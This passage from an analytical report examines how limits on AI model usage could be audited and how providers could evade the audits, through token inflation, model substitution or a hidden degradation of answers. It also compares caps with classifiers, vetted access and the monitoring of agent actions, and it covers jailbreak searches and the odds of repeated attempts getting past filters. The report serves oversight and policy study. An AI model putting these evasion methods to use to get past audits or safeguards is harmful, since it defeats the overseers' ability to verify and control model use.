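Neither test can rule out exempt accounts. An auditor who tests 300 accounts chosen at random and finds the limit on all of them can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one account in 100 is exempt. On a service with a million accounts, nearly 10,000 could still be exempt, and one exempt account with a large allowance may be enough to do what the cap was meant to prevent. The auditor also needs the provider's customer list to draw a random sample, and the list may leave out internal accounts.

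Brief tests also can't reliably show that a limit stayed in force. If the provider switches the limit off for one hour in a 30-day month, an auditor who runs one short test a day at a random moment has only a 4 per cent chance of noticing. The provider might also recognize the auditor and enforce the limit during the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which deals with a different kind of audit, recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic for this reason. That is harder when testing a rate limit, because the auditor has to send a burst of excess requests.

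### Timing the answers

A deliberate delay is easier to check because customers can time the answers they receive. If a provider claims a minimum delay of 40 seconds, a single answer after five seconds disproves the claim for that account.

Timing can also reveal prompt caching. The auditor sends a long new prompt, notes how long the first token takes to arrive, and sends the same prompt again. If the second answer usually starts after half a second instead of two, the provider has probably reused its earlier work. This matters when cached tokens don't count towards the limit. But a provider can hide the difference with a deliberate delay that releases every answer at a fixed time after the request.

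### Signed logs

Logs could cover every account and every hour, which outside tests cannot do. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all return a record of token use with each answer. An auditor could add up these records by customer and by day.

If the provider signs each record, the auditor can detect later changes. To make deletions visible too, the provider can include in each record a hash of the previous one, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters that previous record. If the provider publishes the latest hash every day, it can't remove an old record without creating a mismatch in the hashes.

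But a signature doesn't prove that the provider recorded every request. Customers could check that the log contains their own requests, but a customer with a secret exemption has no reason to report that its requests are missing. When the requests come from the provider's own agents, no outside customer can check that they were logged.

Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' reasoning or tool calls. When a customer sends this material back, the provider can tell whether anyone has changed it. Ansari notes that these signatures don't let a third party verify where the material came from.

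An audit covering a year would also need a year of records, but OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its own for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. Billing totals may last longer but are less detailed.

### Audits of token counts

The counts in a log may also be false. Customers pay for reasoning tokens they never see. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) introduces PALACE, which estimates the number of hidden reasoning tokens from the question and the answer.

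Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested PALACE and two other audit methods against a dishonest provider, and defeated all three.

| Method | What the auditor checks | How the provider cheats | Average inflation of the token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether samples of the hidden reasoning fit the answer in meaning | Submits the same reasoning many times over | 1,469% |
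| PALACE | Whether the count fits the predicted length | Supplies misleading data for training the predictor | 247% |
| Statistical audit | Whether the counts are plausible overall, given the visible reasoning | Reports some counts too high and others too low | 50.85% |

With CoIn, the provider commits to a reasoning text by submitting hashes of 256-token blocks. The hashes stop it from changing the text later, but they don't prove that the model wrote the text while answering. An auditor could reject exact duplicates, but the provider can get around this by adding a few tokens to each copy. When Hoque and colleagues did this with randomly repeated blocks, the average inflation fell only from 550 to 537 per cent. PALACE's estimate was also easy to inflate. Adding the word "boxed" to the end of an answer raised it by 82 tokens on average.

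These methods look for providers that overcharge by reporting too many tokens. A provider hiding a breach of a cap would instead report too few, and customers have little reason to complain about a low bill. Hoque and colleagues didn't test that case, but their main criticism still applies, because the provider supplies the evidence. They conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence from outside the provider's control, such as attestation, a cryptographic proof, or a third party that reruns the same requests.

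*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines the answers instead of the reported counts. A dishonest provider can secretly make a model write longer answers, but the effect levels off, so a second push for length adds little. The auditor therefore pushes for longer answers and looks at how they change. Seven of the 15 real services tested behaved in a way consistent with padding, though this does not prove that they cheated. Padding would make a token cap tighter than it looks, since customers would use up their quota on unnecessary text.

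### Tests for a substituted model

A cap on a named model means little if the provider serves a different model under the same name. The replacement is usually cheaper, but a provider could also serve a stronger model to get around a restriction.

TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs only the text of the answers and a copy of the claimed model. The auditor runs the copy on each answer and calculates how surprising the text is. A token's surprise is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave it. The score for an answer is

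*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers also use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These differences tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor picks the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The auditor suspects a substitution if there are more of these than an honest provider would plausibly produce under any of 16 to 19 tested settings.

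One audit uses 200 requests, costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. On 26 services that appeared honest, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. The researchers also simulated a provider that replaced 10 per cent of its answers. The audit had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types, and the median was 99 per cent. In one combination, where an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform stood in for a newer one, the chance was zero, and it rose to only 7 per cent when the older model supplied a quarter of the answers.

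Even a low false-alarm rate becomes a problem when an auditor tests regularly. If each monthly test had a 6.9 per cent chance of falsely accusing an honest provider, and the tests were independent, the provider would have a 58 per cent chance of at least one false accusation in a year. An auditor should therefore repeat a positive test before acting on it.

*API-TAIL* also reports results for the rank-based test from 2025, which detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions. Those results come from the developers of a rival method, who used their own adapted version of the test. Both methods require access to the claimed model, so anyone can use them to check a company that hosts an open-weight model, but an auditor would need the developer's help to test Claude or GPT.

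### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic announced a limit that would have been very difficult for customers to detect. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the announcement was on page 13 of Claude Fable 5's system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. Anthropic planned to make answers subtly worse when a prompt seemed to be "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. It said the change "will not be visible to the user".

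Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Other critics worried that academics could no longer measure the model properly. Late on the day after the release, Anthropic dropped the hidden degradation and said it would instead tell customers when it moved such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

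The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* gives the official purpose as preventing foreign adversaries and rival companies from using Claude to improve their own technology. It also cites a report by The Information that developers suspected Anthropic of reserving its best technology for its own products. Outsiders could not have determined the motive from Claude's answers, because either one could produce the same degradation.

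None of the usual tests would have worked well on this limit. A burst test would have found no refusals, and the token counts might have looked normal. An auditor could have compared the public model with an unrestricted copy, but customers had no such copy. Even with one, if the hidden limit lowered the success rate from 70 to 60 per cent, the auditor would have needed about 350 prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The critics were reacting to Anthropic's announcement rather than to a measurement.

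A hidden limit can also mislead people who are testing something else. A researcher who measured Fable 5's ability to develop language models might have got too low a result. A government that relied on this result could underestimate what Anthropic's staff could do with the unrestricted model.

When the switch is visible, customers can at least find mistakes. The day after the release, a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw that the question triggered a switch to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. If the model had silently given a slightly worse answer, the reporter might not have noticed.

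There is still an argument for secrecy, since users who know they have triggered a limit can reword the request and try again. A provider could keep the triggers secret from customers but disclose them to an independent auditor, who would also get access to the unrestricted model for comparison.

### Attestation and repeated runs

Attestation provides evidence from hardware. The machine loads the provider's software into a protected area that the operator can't secretly alter. It then calculates a hash of the software and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor compares this hash with the hash of a version they have already inspected. If the two match, the machine started with the approved limit in place.

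Ansari estimates that attestation for hosted models could be ready in two to three years. Google's cloud service and some Nvidia chips already support the underlying technology, but none of the four providers offers it through its model API.

Attestation covers only the machines the auditor knows about, so a second copy of the model could run without a limit on an unlisted machine. The software must also store its running total securely, or the operator could reset the day's count by restarting the machine.

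A cryptographic proof could show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. Creating such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computation, and Ansari expects a practical version in five to ten years.

A check that is possible sooner is for an auditor to rerun a sample of the logged requests. Rerunning 1 per cent of them takes about 1 per cent of the original compute. If the provider has falsified one record in 100 and the auditor can recognize a false record, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain at least one. But the auditor needs the model's weights and the customers' stored text, which creates security and privacy risks. The auditor also cannot find requests that the provider never logged.

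### Total compute and power

An auditor could look for unlogged requests by comparing the log with the data centre's total capacity. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips could each process 2,000 tokens a second, or about 1.7 trillion tokens a day in total. If the log shows 1.2 trillion, the chips may have been idle for part of the day, done other work, or processed half a trillion unlogged tokens.

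The comparison is too coarse to detect small violations. A 10 per cent error in the estimate of the centre's total output is about 170 billion tokens, enough for more than 3,000 cyber attempts at AISI's larger budget of 50 million tokens each. Caching and differences between models would make the estimate even less certain.

Electricity use gives an even rougher estimate, because an outsider can't tell from a chip's power consumption which model it is running or for whom. Data centres have power meters, but none of the providers Ansari examined reports energy use for each request. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as speculative but expects European rules on energy reporting to create demand for it.

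For rented chips, the cloud company's bills can supply independent figures, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that cloud companies can work out the number of operations from these bills without reading customers' data. The cloud companies can't always tell whether a customer is training a model or using a finished one, though the number of chips and how they are connected offer some clues.

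### The developer's own use

An outsider can't infer from a limit on customers what the developer's own staff and agents can do. Staff may have separate accounts or run the model on machines that the public service doesn't use. This gap matters most when the danger comes from the developer's own agents, or from AI that speeds up AI research inside the company. A limit that covers only customers also increases the developer's advantage over everyone else. Martin Casado, an investor in one of Anthropic's customers and competitors, predicted in April 2026 that only the companies that make the most powerful models would soon have access to them.

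An auditor could treat the company's own use like a customer's, with a quota for each team and a log of the tokens it uses. Egan and Heim similarly suggest that companies that train models on their own chips could keep the same records as a cloud company. Total compute is an especially useful measure here because it includes internal work even if the company doesn't log it as requests.

Ansari cites Pistillo's finding that the European Union's AI Act applies to systems companies use internally, with only narrow exceptions. According to Ansari, nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties apply to the day-to-day use of a model.

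### Ansari's ratings

Ansari rated how soon each mechanism could be in use and how well it would work against opponents with different resources. Here, an operator is a company or state that runs the model for others.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Low-capability user | State-level user | Low-capability operator | State-level operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limiting | Deployable now | Adequate | Partial | Adequate | Partial |
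| Token accounting | Deployable now | Adequate | Adequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Attestation | 2 to 3 years | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partial | Partial |
| Cryptographic proofs | 5 to 10 years | Not applicable | Not applicable | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Power monitoring | Speculative | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |

"Deployable now" means that a large provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, not that an outsider can verify it. Ansari classifies rate limiting as only partial, even against users and operators of medium capability.

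Some of the ratings are hard to accept. Ansari gives rate limiting partial credit against a state-level operator because the operator would still need a commercial platform to operate at large scale, but a state with its own data centres would not need one. Ansari also rates attestation as adequate against a medium-capability operator but only partial against a weaker one, although a control should work at least as well against a weaker opponent. The ratings are therefore best read as a rough guide.

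Two of the sources Ansari cites for rate limiting also give it less support than the paper suggests. Egan and Heim leave inference compute outside their scope and concentrate on customers who train advanced models, but Ansari says they present rate limiting as a point of regulatory control, like the controls on banks. Their closest argument is that a cloud company can restrict or shut off access to its chips at any time. They refer readers to O'Brien and colleagues for oversight of models already in use.

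Ansari also cites *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) for the idea of rate limiting as a verifiable tool of international governance. That paper's proposal is much more general: an international organization that might monitor compliance with AI rules and control inputs such as computing power. The claim also fits poorly with Ansari's own ratings, in which rate limiting is a main tool for national regulators and cloud platforms but only a supporting one in international agreements.

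### Does any law require a limit?

Ansari compared three sets of rules on powerful AI models.

| Rules | Training threshold | Status in September 2026 | Rules on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | 10^25 operations | In force | None |
| United States Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked | None |
| United Kingdom's code of practice for frontier AI | Comparable, but less specific | Emerging, without legal force | None |

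None of the three rules limits inference or requires anyone to audit a limit. This suggests a gap in the best-known rules, but it doesn't rule out such a duty elsewhere by December 2026.

Companies can also make voluntary commitments, but these bind only the companies that sign them. Ansari argues that companies cannot run a credible attestation scheme if they also set all the standards, because an independent body must certify the results.

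Existing kinds of business audit could provide a check without a new law. Anthropic, for example, publishes a SOC 2 Type II certification, which requires an outside auditor to examine whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. In a similar audit of rate limits, the auditor could sample changes to the settings, look for exempt accounts and compare internal use with the logs. This would be better evidence that a limit stayed in force than occasional burst tests, although the auditor would still depend on the access the company grants.

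An international check would be harder to agree on. Ho and colleagues describe options ranging from countries reporting on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres, comparable to those for nuclear material. More intrusive inspections are harder to agree on, partly because governments worry about exposing state secrets.

Reporting rules may achieve little without penalties. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, according to Egan and Heim, but so did evasion. Some customers split large transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold, just as an AI customer could split a large job among several accounts or companies.

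### Proposals to meter inference or cap research compute

Some proposals would make governments responsible for the limits. One plan for slowing AI progress in an emergency would cap the total compute AI companies may use for research and development. Companies below the cap would pay a tax that rises with their use, and a separate cap on individual training runs would make evasion harder. The plan would also tax the use of models above a certain capability level to slow job losses. Governments could adjust both measures as evidence accumulated.

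The research cap would cover the internal use that customer limits miss, but an auditor would have to distinguish research from other work. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and may use 30,000 of them for research. If it uses another 5,000 for research but reports them as serving customers, it exceeds its allowance by a sixth. It could also set up a subsidiary that buys access like any other customer and uses it for research.

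Better algorithms would weaken a fixed research cap, just as they weaken a fixed token cap. Ansari estimates that, on the most demanding benchmarks, the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three a year. Progress could also jump when the cap ends, because companies could start using all the chips they had accumulated for research at once.

Another objection is that China might not slow down. The plan's defenders reply that an international agreement could become possible, or that the United States could gain a large enough lead to act alone, but neither is certain.

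A tax on inference would need reliable token counts, and it would give providers a new reason to underreport them. It would also raise privacy concerns if officials had to read requests to decide which uses to tax. Ansari compares detailed monitoring of individual requests to the surveillance of communications. A tax based only on total tokens would be less intrusive, but it would tax a medical question and an attack on a computer network at the same rate.

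O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that some rules should take effect only once software makes compliance cheap enough. A government could apply this to inference limits by waiting until attested token counts are available at a reasonable cost, but the limits might then arrive after the danger they were meant to address.

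## What do limits cost, and when do other controls work better?

A rate limit, such as a token cap, restricts all heavy use of a model, whatever its purpose. Nobody can get around a token cap by disguising a request, because the cap depends only on how many tokens the request uses. But the cap also slows honest people who need a lot of tokens, and it doesn't stop a harmful request that needs few.

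Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue for caps in a related field in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that use inputs designed to make an AI system do so much work that it slows down or stops serving other people. Software that tries to detect such inputs can fail badly. One attack, ReasoningBomb, got past three kinds of detector at least 98 per cent of the time. They write that a cap that doesn't classify inputs "has no bypass rate". Attackers who keep adapting their inputs to get past a detector still cannot change a cap's threshold.

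This argument is weaker for misuse. A limit of 10,000 tokens per request directly limits the damage from a latency attack, because the harm is the extra computation. In misuse, the harm can come from what the tokens contain, which the limit does not control.

A harmful task can also be small. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model took 31 minutes to write a program that exploits an already disclosed security flaw in Windows. If the model wrote 100 tokens a second, it produced 186,000 tokens, which would cost $9.30 at Mythos 5's price of $50 per million. Even if the input made the bill ten times higher, the total of $93 would be well under a $500 monthly cap.

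How much a limit harms honest users depends on where the operator sets the threshold. In one test that Gu and colleagues describe, limiting an image-recognition program to ten detected objects removed nearly all the false objects an attacker had created. The same limit would make the program miss real objects in a crowded street. They consider caps to do little harm where normal use has a natural maximum, such as the number of objects in a road scene. Reasoning has no such maximum, because nobody knows how much the next legitimate question will need.

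### Honest users with heavy workloads

Some legitimate customers use far more tokens than most attackers would need. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month to help protect its networks. That is enough for 6,000 cyber attempts at AISI's larger budget of 50 million tokens each. A single cap for all customers would either cut NATO's use or allow every customer thousands of attempts a month.

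Defenders often need more compute than attackers, because they have to find and repair many flaws while an attacker may need only one. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the kernel, or core, of the widely used Linux operating system and preparing patches for 948 potential issues. That averages about $1,270 per issue. Flaws vary in difficulty, but at that rate an attacker with a $500 monthly cap could pay for one in less than three months. A defender would need 200 years to pay for the whole project under the same cap, or six months under a monthly cap of $200,000.

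A spending cap that rises with past purchases restricts defenders with little money most. When Anthropic announced its Cyber Mission in October 2026, it said that people who protect critical infrastructure and open-source software faced "severe resource shortages". It offered open-source projects free security scans. A provider could also give such groups higher limits, but it would first have to check who they are.

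Programmers also ran into limits in 2026. In March, PYMNTS described daily caps, weekly allowances and switches to weaker models, and attributed them to rising infrastructure costs. People building applications with Claude regularly had to stop until their daily allowance reset. Anthropic doubled its limits at off-peak hours until 28 March, but blocked outside tools that posed as its own software to get around subscription limits. PYMNTS didn't measure how much work customers lost or how many switched to another provider.

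Limits give customers a reason to switch providers. A customer who reaches a cap halfway through a project can wait, pay more or move to a provider with looser limits. If the customer moves, the first provider loses the income and can no longer see what the customer is doing. An attacker has the same options. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that restrictions on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

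### How people respond to a delay

A deliberate delay may also change what people think of an answer. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 American adults who already used AI assistants. Each person worked with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every answer to begin. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

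About half the participants did three creative tasks, such as writing a slogan for a product. The others did three advice tasks, such as judging a memo about whether to accept a job offer. Everyone then rated the answers from 1 to 7.

The longer waits did not significantly change how often people sent prompts or copied text. The type of task mattered more: people sent an average of 6.2 prompts for the creative tasks and 5.1 for the advice tasks. These results suggest a short delay would do little to reduce ordinary use. Over six prompts, waiting 20 seconds each time instead of 2 adds less than two minutes.

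Perceptions did change, with the average rating for thoughtfulness rising from 5.76 after 2-second waits to 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. People also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but 20 seconds brought no further benefit. About 31 per cent of those who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

A delay added for safety could therefore make the model seem more careful than it is. *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, NYU Tandon's summary of the study, warns that people may place undue trust in slower systems. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the three waits. Ratings of thoughtfulness differed by only about a third of a point, and participants faced no real consequences for accepting bad advice.

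Pauses may also be useful as what designers call "positive friction", small obstacles that make people stop and think. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-explained delays helped people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and rely on it less. In their own study, however, only five people, all of whom had waited 9 seconds, said they had used the wait to plan their next question or reread the instructions. A pause may work better if the software gives users a task during it, such as predicting what the answer should include.

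A provider could reduce the risk of misplaced trust by telling users why they are waiting. A message such as "analyzing your request" would increase that risk if the computer had already finished the answer. Even with an honest explanation, a delay wouldn't be suitable everywhere. Tan and colleagues warn that short artificial waits could be risky in health care and other urgent work.

### Five alternatives to a usage limit

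Providers can also control what people do with a model by examining requests, checking customers or restricting the model itself. A content classifier is a separate AI system that blocks the main model's answer when it detects signs of misuse. With vetted access, customers must show who they are and why they need a dangerous function. A provider can send risky requests to a weaker model, or not release a model at all.

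| Control | What it can stop | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit or quota | Harm that needs many tokens | All heavy users | The task is small, or the attacker opens more accounts |
| Deliberate delay | Harm that has to happen before a deadline | People with urgent work or long chains of requests | The attacker prepares in advance or has time to wait |
| Content classifier | Requests that it recognizes as dangerous | Honest people who work on similar subjects | The attacker disguises the request or splits it into harmless-looking parts |
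| Vetted access | Use of a dangerous function by unapproved people | Honest people who have to wait or do not qualify | An approved user misuses the model, or someone steals an account |
| Weaker substitute model | Tasks beyond the substitute's ability | People whose harmless requests go to the substitute | The substitute is good enough for the attack |
| Withheld release | All use by outside customers | Everyone who would have used the model well | Someone steals the weights, a rival releases a similar model, or the developer's own agents cause harm |

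A classifier works better than a quota against the 31-minute exploit, because the request itself is dangerous. A quota is more useful against distillation or mass-produced misinformation, where each request may look harmless and the harm comes from the total. It can also help when a provider has no classifier yet for a newly discovered danger, as in the hypothetical incident from O'Brien and colleagues.

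A biologist who asks a few questions a day would never notice a generous quota but might trigger a classifier constantly. A programmer who sends thousands of ordinary requests would probably hit the quota often and rarely trigger the classifier. Security teams may have trouble with both, because they work on dangerous subjects and use a lot of compute.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier detected a risky request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. Claude Mythos 5 didn't have these cybersecurity safeguards, and only a small group of approved defenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

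Since April, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations. In a later update on that programme, Anthropic said that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic used classifiers, a weaker substitute model and vetting instead of withholding the model from general release.

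The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, although nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests. Separately, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the safeguards, and found none. AISI made progress towards one during a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it wants to make any that remain slow and costly enough that it can detect them before people use them at scale. It also keeps all requests to models of this class for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

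This caution also inconvenienced honest users. Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but biologists and chemists were affected much more because the substitute model, Opus 4.8, handled most requests in their fields. Opus 4.8 is also strong at hacking. It solved about three quarters of the challenges at full budget in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, so the arrangement also depends on that model's own safeguards.

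By October, the vetting programme had three levels, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. All three included a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but with different safeguards. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* sets out who could apply:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents and analysing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply, and Anthropic aims to reply within days.
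- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them. Only organizations can apply, and a review may take weeks.
- Specialized Access is for a few organizations that test systems such as power grids, aircraft and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

In Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attack attempts at some point under Defense Access. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the attacks. A mistake in vetting could therefore give an attacker most of the model's offensive ability, although Red Team Access still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware.

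Anthropic did limit use of Fable 5 at its launch, but for a different reason. Subscribers could use the model at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would have to buy usage credits. Anthropic said that demand was hard to predict and that it would restore normal access when it had enough capacity.

### Restricted cyber functions in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar choice in September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, with suitable tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step instructions. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version could review code for security problems but blocked the creation of exploits. OpenAI first offered the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through Daybreak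 Blue.

A token cap would also have been a poor control for Astra. In OpenAI's tests, Astra exploited recent browser flaws much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer output tokens, so the same cap would have restricted Astra less even though it was the more dangerous model.

OpenAI relied instead on several safeguards that examine content. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers, and made the model refuse more requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. It also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, at "significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A quota takes much less compute to run, since the provider already counts tokens.

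OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may have to review the next action. A task sent through the API stops instead. The pause is the closest thing in OpenAI's plan to a deliberate delay, but it affects only activity that the monitor flags as suspicious.

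Fortune reports that OpenAI also sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This gives the company a commercial incentive to offer vetted access and approve customers for it, though it doesn't make the programme unsafe.

Approval for Daybreak Blue changed what customers could ask for much more than how many tokens they could use. In September, when the programme still ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* listed a top limit of 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute. By November, ordinary customers could reach the same limits with Astra. The limits for approved defenders also rose automatically with use and spending, and OpenAI said the limits were meant to ensure "fair and reliable access".

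OpenAI withheld a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Withholding a model prevents misuse by customers but doesn't remove the risk from training or internal use, so OpenAI also isolates models during training and monitors all internal use that involves tools.

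### Limits on blocked requests

Neither company named a general usage limit among its main safeguards against dangerous cyber use. A limit can still support a classifier by restricting how often someone can try to get past it. Anthropic does this by setting stricter limits for customers who are repeatedly blocked.

Suppose a provider's safeguards let one harmful attempt in 1,000 through, and the attempts are independent. Someone who can make 5,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed. If the provider suspends an account after 100 blocked requests, the chance of success falls to about 10 per cent. With ten accounts, it rises to 63 per cent, so the provider also has to recognize accounts that belong to the same person.

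A limit of 100 blocked requests would rarely affect most honest customers. If the filters wrongly block one legitimate request in 1,000, a customer would send about 100,000 requests before reaching it. Security researchers would reach it much sooner because their work resembles an attack, so the provider would need to vet them and give them a separate allowance.
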